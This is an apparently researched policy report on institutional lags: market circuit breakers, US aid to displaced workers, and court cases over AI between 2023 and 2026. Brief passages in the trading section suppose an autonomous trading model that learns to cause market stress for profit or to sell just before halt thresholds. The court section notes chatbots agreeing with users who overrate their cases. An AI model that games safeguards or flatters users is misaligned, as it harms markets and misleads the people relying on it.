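A preset limit works at machine speed because people make the difficult decision beforehand. The Chicago exchange's software compared market conditions with a threshold and paused trading for five seconds, without anyone having to work out who was selling or why. Knight's staff, by contrast, were trying to diagnose a fault while it cost the firm millions of dollars a minute. Some proposals to slow AI development also rely on thresholds set in advance.

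Trading limits do not prevent harm that occurs within their thresholds. The market-wide halts in place in May 2010 did not trigger because the fall was too small. Knight had a separate price check, but it allowed prices to move by up to 9.5% and did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%. A share price can move that much over 45 minutes without moving 10% in any five-minute period, so even the new trading halts would not necessarily have been triggered.

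Uncoordinated limits can also cause trouble. Each firm that paused on 6 May was protecting itself sensibly, but together they left the market with almost no buyers. A price limit also doesn't show whether traders are reacting to something real. *The Dominance of Data and the Need for New Tools*, an SEC speech, describes how Tesla announced a new "W" model, a watch, as an April Fools' joke. Trading programs reacted to it as real news and pushed the share price up within a minute.

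The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that many firms might take similar positions because they relied on the same few AI models. It also warned that a model that chooses its own strategy could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In September 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, discussed in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI and Financial Regulation* how regulators could encourage innovation while keeping the financial system stable as AI becomes more autonomous.

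Trading halts would still interrupt a sudden fall that such models caused, though an adaptive model could learn the thresholds and sell just before a halt. Halts would help much less against models that built up the same risky position over months, with every trade inside the limits. AIG's swaps posed that kind of danger, which regulators could have detected only with data on who owed what to whom.

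### The lags in swaps and in high-speed trading

| Lag | Swaps | Trading halts | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | January 1993, exemption, to October 1997, auditors' report on losses: 4 years 9 months | 6 May to 18 May 2010, preliminary findings: 12 days | Complete before the crash; start unclear |
| Decision | October 1997 to July 2010, Dodd-Frank Act: 12 years 9 months | 18 May to 10 June 2010: 23 days | May 2010, proposal, to July 2012, rule: 2 years 2 months |
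| Enforcement | July 2010 to March 2013, first compulsory clearing: 2 years 8 months | June 2010, exchanges start using the halts: about a week | July 2012 to 2021, older system closes: about 9 years |
| Correction | September 2008, AIG rescue, to July 2010: 1 year 10 months, inside the decision lag | October 2010, Berman describes price bands, to April 2013: 2 years 6 months | Cost overrun since the 2016 plan; review open in 2026 |

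The dates for swaps depend on which harm counts. The 360 losses the auditors identified mostly involved dealers and dissatisfied customers, not a company that could endanger the whole financial system. If that larger danger was recognized only when AIG collapsed, Congress took less than two years to decide, and the long delay before the collapse was a failure to look for the danger.

The flash crash was much easier to recognise, because it was public and everybody could see that a penny a share was the wrong price. It also did little lasting damage, since the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, whereas cancelling AIG's swaps in September 2008 would have passed the losses on to the banks that had bought them.

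## American help for workers displaced by trade, the pandemic and AI

Displaced workers are people who have lost their jobs because the jobs themselves have gone. How they fare depends partly on how soon help reaches them. In the United States, most help comes through unemployment insurance, which the states run under a 1935 federal law. It usually replaces less than half of a worker's wages, for up to 26 weeks. From 1962 to 2022, the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme offered longer payments and free training to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. A 1988 law also requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs.

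Chinese imports strained this system for about two decades, and the pandemic overwhelmed it within a fortnight. AI could do either.

### Comparing places by their exposure to Chinese imports

China opened to foreign trade and investment in the early 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. Most economists expected the losses in America to be mild and widely spread. They thought that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would move to other industries or towns, and the pressure on wages would spread thinly across everyone with similar skills.

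In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this by comparing commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local job market. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, use a later version of their measure:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports ÷ American purchases of that industry's goods)

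Suppose Chinese furniture imports grow by an amount equal to 15% of all the furniture Americans buy. If furniture makers employ 20% of the workers in one zone and 2% in another, furniture adds 3 points to the first zone's exposure and 0.3 to the second's.

Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more furniture from all producers, which would help local factories. The economists therefore use only the part of the growth they can predict from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. If sales of Chinese furniture surge in Germany and Japan, American demand is unlikely to be the cause.

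The losses were concentrated and long-lasting. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that the import surge levelled off around 2010 but that exposed zones were still worse off in 2019. It estimates that import competition cut the share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, just over half of the total decline. About 86% of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate. Government benefits replaced very little of the lost income, and most of the increase in benefits came from Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older and disabled people.

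A 2014 study by the three economists and Jae Song followed individual workers' earnings. Over the whole period from 1992 to 2007, a manufacturing worker in a heavily exposed industry earned less than a similar worker in a lightly exposed one, and the total gap was about 46% of one year's pay.

### Places recovered, but their workers mostly did not

The 2025 follow-up uses employment records from 43 states to track the same people from 2000 to 2019. In a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, manufacturing had lost about one job in seven by 2019, compared with an average zone. Jobs outside manufacturing had replaced some of these by 2010 and then grew quickly, until the zone had gained more jobs than it had lost. But the share of adults in work was still about one percentage point lower.

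Both results can be true because the population grew too. Suppose 700 of a zone's 1,000 adults have jobs. If the zone gains 21 jobs and 50 adults, 721 of its 1,050 adults have jobs, and the employment rate falls from 70% to 68.7%.

The new jobs went disproportionately to women, graduates, Hispanic people and immigrants, and many of the new workers had been children in 2000. Most of these jobs were in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants. In 2000, 83% of manufacturing workers without a degree worked in industries that paid well for a given level of skill, compared with 37% of workers without a degree in other sectors. Former factory workers were more likely than similar workers in other zones to be out of work or in lower-paid jobs, and less likely to have taken a job in another zone.

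### How many jobs did the country lose?

The comparison between zones measures how much worse exposed places did than others, not the national loss. Suppose cheap Chinese parts create 1,000 jobs in each of two zones, while competition from finished goods destroys 1,500 in one of them. The exposed zone ends up 1,500 jobs behind the other, but the two together gain 500.

*You Autor Know* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research organisation, makes this objection to the economists' national totals, which range from about 1 million manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 to about 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011. The essay also collects studies with smaller estimates. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel improved the statistical method and found an effect 55% smaller than the 2013 paper's. Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value that China itself added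 to its exports, since a "Chinese" phone may contain American parts. The difference they found between zones was also about 55% smaller. Bloom and colleagues found that new jobs outside manufacturing more than made up for the losses within the same zones.

Trade with China also created export jobs. According to AEI's *Learning the Right Lessons from the China Shock*, Feenstra, Ma and Xu estimate that imports eliminated 533,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011 and exports added 411,000. *Lessons from U.S.-China Trade Relations*, a research review by Caliendo and Parro (2022), concludes that China does not seem to have been the main cause of the decline in manufacturing employment. Without Chinese competition, many of the same jobs might still have been lost to factories in Vietnam or to new machines.

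These objections cast serious doubt on the national totals, but they matter less to a programme for displaced workers. A new export job in Seattle does not restore the wages of a furniture worker in North Carolina, and a furniture worker who had lost a job to a machine would have needed the same help. The 2025 follow-up finds the growth outside manufacturing that the critics emphasise, but most of it came after 2010 and went to people other than the displaced workers.

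### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Politicians had anticipated this problem half a century earlier. *Lessons from Past Trade Adjustment Policies* (Leibenluft, 2026) traces the idea to 1954, when the president of the steelworkers' union proposed help for workers who lost their jobs to imports. A presidential commission rejected the proposal by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy revived it as part of his plan to lower tariffs, and Congress created the programme in 1962.

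For the next seven years the programme helped nobody. Workers had to prove that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their layoffs, and the tariff commission interpreted this strict rule narrowly. It rejected the first 26 petitions and did not approve one until November 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974 and set a 60-day deadline for decisions, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration cut payments and judged petitions more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to less than 15% in 1981, and unions came to call the programme "burial insurance".

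The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023) describes how the program worked in its final years. A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency petitioned the Department of Labor, where an investigator decided whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If it had, each worker could ask the state for training. Those who enrolled could also receive weekly payments after their unemployment benefits ran out, for up to 130 weeks in all.

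Workers aged 50 and over could take wage insurance, which paid half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A machinist who had earned $50,000 a year and accepted a job at $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year.

The programme was small compared with the job losses. By the higher estimates, Chinese competition destroyed up to two million jobs over the decade. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Workers who qualified often waited months or years after losing their jobs before they received help.

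### Did the training work?

For decades, evaluations suggested that the programme did little good even for the people it reached. A 2012 study by the research firm Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years, participants had caught up in employment and earnings but had not made up for the time they spent in training. The study put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. But workers who choose two years of training may have worse prospects to begin with, and four years, several of them in a deep recession, may be too short to judge an investment in new skills.

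*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses a better comparison, based on differences between investigators. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some approved far more than others. Two groups of workers with equally strong cases could therefore get different decisions because one had a more lenient investigator. Hyman used these differences and 20 years of earnings records to estimate how approval affected workers.

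According to Leibenluft's summary of the results, workers who retrained gave up about $10,000 while studying and earned about $50,000 more over ten years. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to a stronger job market. The gains faded over time only in states where training was short. The method mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, because any investigator would approve a very strong petition and reject a hopeless one. It is still more convincing than comparing people who chose training with people who did not.

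Hyman, Kovak and Leive studied wage insurance by comparing workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Eligibility made workers 8% to 17% more likely to be employed during the first two years and raised their total earnings over four years by $18,000. They estimate that the insurance more than paid for itself through added taxes and reduced benefits.

The programme therefore seems to have failed mainly because it reached too few people and reached them too late. This shortfall also had political consequences. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where the government had rejected more of the workers' petitions.

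### The lapse in 2022

Congress usually renewed the programme as part of a bargain over new trade agreements. When neither party wanted new agreements, supporters lost their leverage. The House of Representatives passed bills with an extension in November 2021 and February 2022, but the Senate left it out both times. Service workers lost their eligibility in July 2021, and a year later the Department of Labor had to stop approving any workers.

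People kept applying for help, and the Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) counts 1,147 petitions, covering about 192,000 workers, that were still undecided in March 2025. Some workers whose petitions had succeeded lost their help because their employers had not laid them off by the deadline. They included about 1,900 workers at an Electrolux plant in Tennessee. The department has since shut down its petition system.

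### The pandemic: a law in days and payments in weeks

In March 2020, by contrast, the harm was obvious and millions of people needed money at once. About 282,000 people claimed unemployment benefits in the second week of the month and 3.3 million in the third. On 27 March, the day after the government published the second figure, President Trump signed the CARES Act. It added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July, extended benefits by 13 weeks and covered self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary system excludes.

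The Labor Department's inspector general calculated that after the law passed, states took 25 days on average to begin paying the $600 supplement, 38 days to begin paying the self-employed and 50 days to begin paying the extended benefits. Before the pandemic, states made nearly all first payments of ordinary benefits within three weeks of a claim. By June 2020, they made only about half of them within that time.

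Old computers were partly to blame. New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. But newer systems failed too. Florida's claims website, opened in 2013, crashed so often in April 2020 that officials handed out paper forms. State auditors had repeatedly reported its defects.

State computer systems also limited what Congress could do. Members wanted to replace people's full wages, but many states could not program a separate supplement for each worker, so Congress chose a flat $600 a week, which would replace full wages on average. A worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a $250 benefit would receive $850, far more than the old wage, while one who had earned $1,500 and qualified for $450 would receive $1,050, far less. The economists Ganong, Noel and Vavra estimated that 76% of eligible workers could receive more than they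 had earned.

The money protected households well once it arrived. The Census Bureau estimated that unemployment insurance kept 5.5 million people out of poverty in 2020. Using bank account data, the JPMorgan Chase Institute found that unemployed people who received benefits promptly spent about 10% more than before they lost their jobs, while those who faced delays of a few weeks cut their spending by about 20%.

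### Speed and fraud

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters had taken $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, or 11% to 15% of the benefits states paid. The programme for self-employed workers was especially vulnerable, because at first claimants only had to state that they had lost work because of the pandemic. The inspector general warned about this in May 2020, but Congress did not require documents until late December.

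Trade Adjustment Assistance had the opposite problem. Its officials investigated before they paid, so few undeserving workers got help, but many deserving ones got nothing. Each program's design made one kind of error rare and the other common. Which error is worse depends partly on whether officials can correct it later. A state can sometimes recover a wrong payment, though rarely from criminal gangs, but it cannot undo the eviction of a worker who was wrongly denied help.

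Some of the fraud could have been caught without delaying payments. The inspector general identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments by looking for warning signs such as the same Social Security number in several states, or one belonging to a dead person. A computer can check for these in seconds if states share their records. Better systems could have made payments faster and safer, but states would have had to build them before the emergency.

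### Has AI displaced many workers yet?

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, but people laid off from jobs such as copywriting are unlikely to get that work.

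The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs, while another may replace workers with AI without saying so. Companies can also cut jobs without laying anybody off, by not replacing people who leave.

According to HRD America, unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. But hiring had stalled, and employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls than a month earlier. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The 2026 figures are more recent but less specific, since overall unemployment can be low even when particular occupations suffer heavy losses, just as Britain's handloom weavers were ruined without it showing in average wages.

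The clearest signs of displacement come from narrower groups. Using a large payroll company's records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. The decline followed more than a decade of growth and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the timing does not show how much of it chatbots caused.

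### Which data would reveal a fast shock?

| Data | Delay before publication | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly claims for unemployment benefits | 5 days | Young people who never got a first job; most self-employed workers |
| Monthly jobs report | About 3 weeks after the survey week | Causes; changes in small occupations |
| Job openings, hires and layoffs | About 5 weeks after the month ends | Causes; occupations |
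| Job counts from employers' tax records | About 5 months after the quarter ends | Occupations |
| Jobs and wages by occupation | About 11 months | Rapid changes, since each edition combines three years of surveys |

Weekly unemployment claims would show a sudden wave of layoffs almost at once, as they did in 2020. They would be much less useful if employers stopped hiring graduates, because people who have never worked normally cannot claim benefits. Data can also go missing, as when a government shutdown in autumn 2025 prevented the October household survey and left that month without an official unemployment rate.

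None of these sources records which tasks AI has taken over. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* gives the example of a warehouse where robots begin to move goods while people still pick and pack. Everyone keeps the same occupation, so the change may appear first in shorter hours or weaker pay. But most support starts only after a worker formally loses a job.

This would also make it hard to adapt Trade Adjustment Assistance to AI. The program's investigators could at least look up imports, but no public record shows how much of a paralegal's work a model now does. Leibenluft therefore suggests better benefits for all displaced workers, with automatic eligibility for extra help in high-risk occupations and a fixed deadline for approving it.

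### Notice, retraining and wage insurance

The measures governments adopted in 2025 mostly concerned information and training. In March, New York added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation contributed to the job losses. No employer ticked it in the first few months. In November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed making large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor every quarter. A quarterly report would be more informative than a tick box, but companies would still decide what counted as AI-related.

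A July 2025 federal law extended Pell grants, which help low-income students, to job training courses of 8 to 14 weeks, starting in July 2026. Under the White House's AI plan, also from July 2025, the Department of Labor is to study AI's effects on work and use existing funds for rapid retraining where it can. Neither measure guarantees displaced workers an income while they retrain.

Retraining also works only if the new occupation still needs people when the course ends. If the length of tasks that AI can handle keeps doubling every 131 days, METR's faster estimate, it will grow about 120-fold during the 130 weeks for which trade-displaced workers could receive payments. That makes a long course riskier, though it does not mean the new job will be gone. Wage insurance avoids some of this risk because it pays people to take work that is available now, but it works only while employers are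 hiring.

### What unions have won

Some unions have won contract protections that legislatures have not enacted. Hollywood's screenwriters won a rule barring studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union's 2023 contracts gave hotel workers advance notice of new technology, retraining, and $2,000 in severance pay for each year of service if technology eliminated their jobs. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated equipment.

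Bargaining can be quick because a union and an employer know the work and do not have to wait for national statistics. They can also correct their mistakes. Leibenluft describes how the meatpacker Armour and its unions set up a fund during an earlier wave of automation, struggled at first to help displaced workers, and then improved the fund's mix of retraining and relocation support. But only about 6% of private-sector workers in America belong to a union, and graduates who have not yet found a job have nobody to bargain for them.

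### Seven years, 25 days and an open question

| Lag | Chinese imports | Pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1992, surge begins, to 2001, GAO report on towns hurt by imports: 9 years | Mid-March to 26 March 2020, claims figures: under 2 weeks | May 2023, first layoffs in Goldman's count, to December 2026: over 3½ years, with no official finding of large-scale displacement |
| Decision | None; the programme dated from 1962 | 26 to 27 March 2020: 1 day | No federal programme for workers displaced by AI |
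| Enforcement | Months or years for each worker; 7 years for the original programme, 1962 to 1969 | 25 days on average for the $600 supplement, 38 for the self-employed | Not begun |
| Correction | 2001, GAO finds help limited and short-term, to 2009, expansion: 8 years | May 2020, fraud warning, to December 2020, document rule: 7 months | Not begun |

The 2001 report covered imports in general, so official recognition of the damage from Chinese imports arguably came later. The entry for AI may not be a delay, because an official finding of mass displacement in 2026 would probably have been wrong. In the pandemic, Congress had almost finished the law before the first alarming figures came out. It could act that quickly because the cause of the job losses was obvious and nobody blamed the workers.

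The pandemic law also built on the existing unemployment insurance system, so repairing that system would shorten the next enforcement lag. Congress set aside $2 billion in 2021 to modernise the system and reduce fraud, but took back half in 2023 as part of a deal on the federal debt limit.

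## American courts and AI, 2023–2026

Congress has passed few laws about AI, so people with complaints about it have mostly had to sue under older statutes. Judges have to decide how those statutes apply to a technology that keeps changing while the case is pending. AI also makes lawsuits easier to write, so the same judges could face more of them.

### Three years of *The New York Times v. OpenAI*

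Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it under copyright. American law permits some copying without the owner's consent as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a different purpose from the original.

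The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft at the end of 2023 for copying its articles to build their chatbots. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives dates for many of the filings, though it is one party's account. Hendrix (2026) follows the case to November 2026 in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2023 | The Times sues |
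| February 2024 | OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the case |
| April 2025 | Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan dismisses some claims and takes on a dozen similar cases |
| May to December 2025 | The Times demands 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations; after appeals, OpenAI hands over 20 million |
| March 2026 | A magistrate judge orders OpenAI to produce 88 million more records of its models' output |
| 4 September 2026 | Both sides ask Stein to rule without a trial |
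| 6 November 2026 | Stein accepts 56 briefs from outsiders |

Most of this time went to preliminary motions and evidence. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, counted more than 1,300 entries in the court's record by May 2026. Even with so much evidence, the two sides measure different things. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI found 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million conversations, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI had taken. Both figures could be right, since the first covers the model's output and the second its input.

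The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the foundation thinks that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

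In the authors' parallel case, the parties finished their written arguments in late November. Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) says the court has not yet scheduled a hearing. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) expected a ruling within months and, if the case survives, a trial in 2027. The losing side would then probably appeal.

### A settlement in two years and an appeal in six

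*Bartz v. Anthropic* moved much faster. Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on their books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated their rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". According to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), Anthropic faced a trial that December with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it settled for $1.5 billion. Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

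The authors got a remedy within two years, but the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of training. Other publishers and developers still had no binding answer on training.

The first appellate ruling came from a much older dispute. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in May 2020 for using material from Westlaw, its legal database, to build a rival search tool. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* recounts how Judge Stephanos Bibas decided in September 2023 that a jury should consider fair use, postponed the trial two days before its start date, and in February 2025 reversed himself on nearly every issue and ruled against Ross. An appeals court upheld that result on 29 September 2026, more than six years after the suit began, when Ross was already defunct. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that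 the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, which produces text or images.

### The Anthropic supply-chain dispute

Courts can also rule on AI within months. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had applied that label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

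A federal judge in San Francisco had temporarily blocked one designation by mid-May and found it unlawful in August. The judge considered it unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models could be such a risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

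These cases moved quickly for several reasons. Anthropic was the named target, so it clearly had the right to sue, and it could rely on existing statutes. It could also ask for emergency relief, which courts grant before a final ruling if a plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The Washington case began in an appeals court, without a trial, and the judges could concentrate on the Pentagon's stated reasons.

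The Times is also a clear plaintiff and can sue under an existing statute. But emergency relief is harder to justify because OpenAI could compensate the newspaper for lost sales years later. Fair use also depends on facts that take a long time to gather.

Even the Washington court did not rule until about three weeks after the Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products. On 6 March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove them within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

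A suit filed on 12 November 2026 has fewer of these advantages. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

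The plaintiffs are suing under existing laws written for ordinary commerce, and the worst harm they fear has not happened. California's unfair competition law also normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. The court may spend a long time deciding whether these groups can sue at all before it considers whether frontier AI development is dangerous.

### More plaintiffs without lawyers

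Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, asks whether AI has changed how many people sue in federal court without a lawyer, or "pro se". The study covers about 2.8 million civil cases from the financial years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. Their average quarterly filings rose 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423.

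The self-represented share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 points a year afterward, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. The result held after Cohen-Sasson adjusted for the pandemic and, in a separate test, for differences between courts and types of case. Self-representation rose sharply in civil rights cases but barely changed in intellectual property cases and fell in immigration cases.

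Cohen-Sasson could not observe who had used AI and so looked for signs of it in 12,842 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The complaints came from civil rights and a mixed category of other statutory claims, two large groups where self-representation had risen steeply. Each complaint received a percentile rank for how even its sentence lengths were, how many words typical of AI it contained and how varied its vocabulary was. A complaint counts as AI-flagged if its three ranks average above 75. For example, a complaint with ranks of 90, 80 and 60 averages about 77 and is flagged.

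This method also flags some complaints from before ChatGPT, when hardly anybody could have used such a tool. After subtracting that baseline, the flagged share is 13.9% of recent complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3% of those on standard court forms, which have less room for prose that could reveal AI use. The flagged share rose along with ChatGPT's user numbers, which supports the method, although anything else that grew steadily over the same three years would show a similar pattern.

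| Recent complaints written freely | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases that reached a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment. The gap in dismissals is better established, but the figures for dismissals and early endings cover only finished cases. Many recent cases are still pending, and cases that end early tend to end badly for the plaintiff.

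Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI supplies citations and legal phrasing, while federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, especially if a chatbot agrees with users who overrate their chances. The data cannot separate these explanations.

They also cannot establish how much of the rise AI caused. The extra filings make up about 35% of recent filings by people without lawyers, but only about 10% of the sampled complaints show visible signs of AI after subtracting the baseline. AI may have helped with many others in ways the method does not detect, through research, translation or light editing. Some of the growth may be unrelated to AI.

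### Access to justice and the courts' own use of AI

Many of these plaintiffs probably had no practical way to sue before. Even if the success rate stays low, more filings mean more people get a remedy. At a 5% success rate, for example, 25 more people would win if cheaper drafting brought in another 500 plaintiffs. Cohen-Sasson also points out that a hearing has value even to people who lose, because a court has at least considered their complaint.

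The share of self-represented plaintiffs who obtained a waiver of court fees fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which suggests that the poorest people did not gain the most.

The burden on courts is also easy to exaggerate. Total civil filings rose by only 2.9%, because cases with lawyers declined slightly. But a complaint written without a lawyer can take more work to read, since nobody has filtered out weak claims or put the important facts first. If more of these complaints fail at the first stage of a case, judges and clerks will spend more of their time on that stage.

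Litigants can start using a chatbot immediately, but courts adopt AI more slowly because they have to buy tools through formal procurement, check their reliability and meet ethical standards. Cohen-Sasson calls this "asymmetric adaptation" and recommends training court staff, sorting cases early, setting policies for AI-assisted filings and carefully evaluating tools for courts, instead of banning litigants from using AI.

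Some of the courts' caution is sensible. Software that sorts complaints could save time, but a system trained on past dismissals might give a low score to anything that resembles a failed AI-written complaint, including the few with good claims. A bad sorting tool could harm thousands of cases, far more than a litigant's reliance on a bad chatbot, which mostly harms a single case.

### Are courts too slow to govern AI?

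Wilf-Townsend argues that delay can change the outcome of a case, not just postpone it. In the first months of 2026, the record in the Times case grew from entry 1,082, on access to some chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, on the questioning of an expert. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion. A practice becomes harder to forbid once an industry has built on it, as in the Collingridge dilemma.

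AI models also became far more capable. At METR's faster doubling time of 131 days, the length of tasks they can handle would have grown about 180-fold between the Times's complaint and the September 2026 motions. The legal question changed much less, because developers still train models on copied text, but ruling against them became more costly.

The rulings so far are consistent with this argument but do not prove it. Ross lost when it no longer had a business to protect, and Alsup held Anthropic liable for piracy without threatening training itself. But Ross had also used a competitor's material to build a rival product, and judges might have disapproved of pirated books at any time.

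Delay can also hurt AI companies. Wilf-Townsend notes that health-care firms may avoid useful AI tools because nobody knows who would be liable for a mistake. Lawmakers could shorten the delay with agency rules, clear safe harbours, independent auditors or faster court procedures, and judges could rule without waiting for so much evidence.

Case-by-case law has an advantage over an early statute, though, because judges can confine a ruling to facts they have examined. The appeals court treated the Ross case as an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and left generative AI to later courts. A 2023 law that allowed or banned training might have ignored the difference between training on an article and reproducing it in an answer. Bibas could also change his mind without a legislature having to repeal a law.

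In *AI v. the Law*, Long mentions another defence of legal lag, which is that it avoids "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its regulators. This defence is less convincing, because companies can gain influence over courts and governments by growing while the law is unsettled.

Waiting for courts to rule is easiest to defend when money can compensate for the harm. OpenAI, for example, could pay publishers in 2028 for articles it copied in 2023. This argument does not apply to irreversible harms, and it depends on cases reaching judgment, which settlements often prevent. Congress could decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, just as state legislatures could have overridden the nineteenth-century rules on workplace accidents.

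### Five months for a designation, nearly three years for training

| Lag | *Times v. OpenAI* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Anthropic's designations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | December 2023, suit, to December 2026: nearly 3 years, no finding yet | August 2024, suit, to June 2025, ruling: 10 months | May 2020, suit, to February 2025, ruling: 4 years 9 months | March to August 2026, one designation found unlawful: 5 months |
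| Decision | Not reached | Same ruling | Same ruling | Same ruling |
| Enforcement | Not begun | June 2025 to July 2026, settlement approved: 13 months | February 2025 to September 2026, appeal: 19 months | None for the first designation, already blocked by mid-May |
| Correction | Not begun | None; the case settled before an appeal | September 2023 to February 2025, judge reverses himself: 17 months, inside the recognition lag | Request to rehear the second designation pending since October 2026 |

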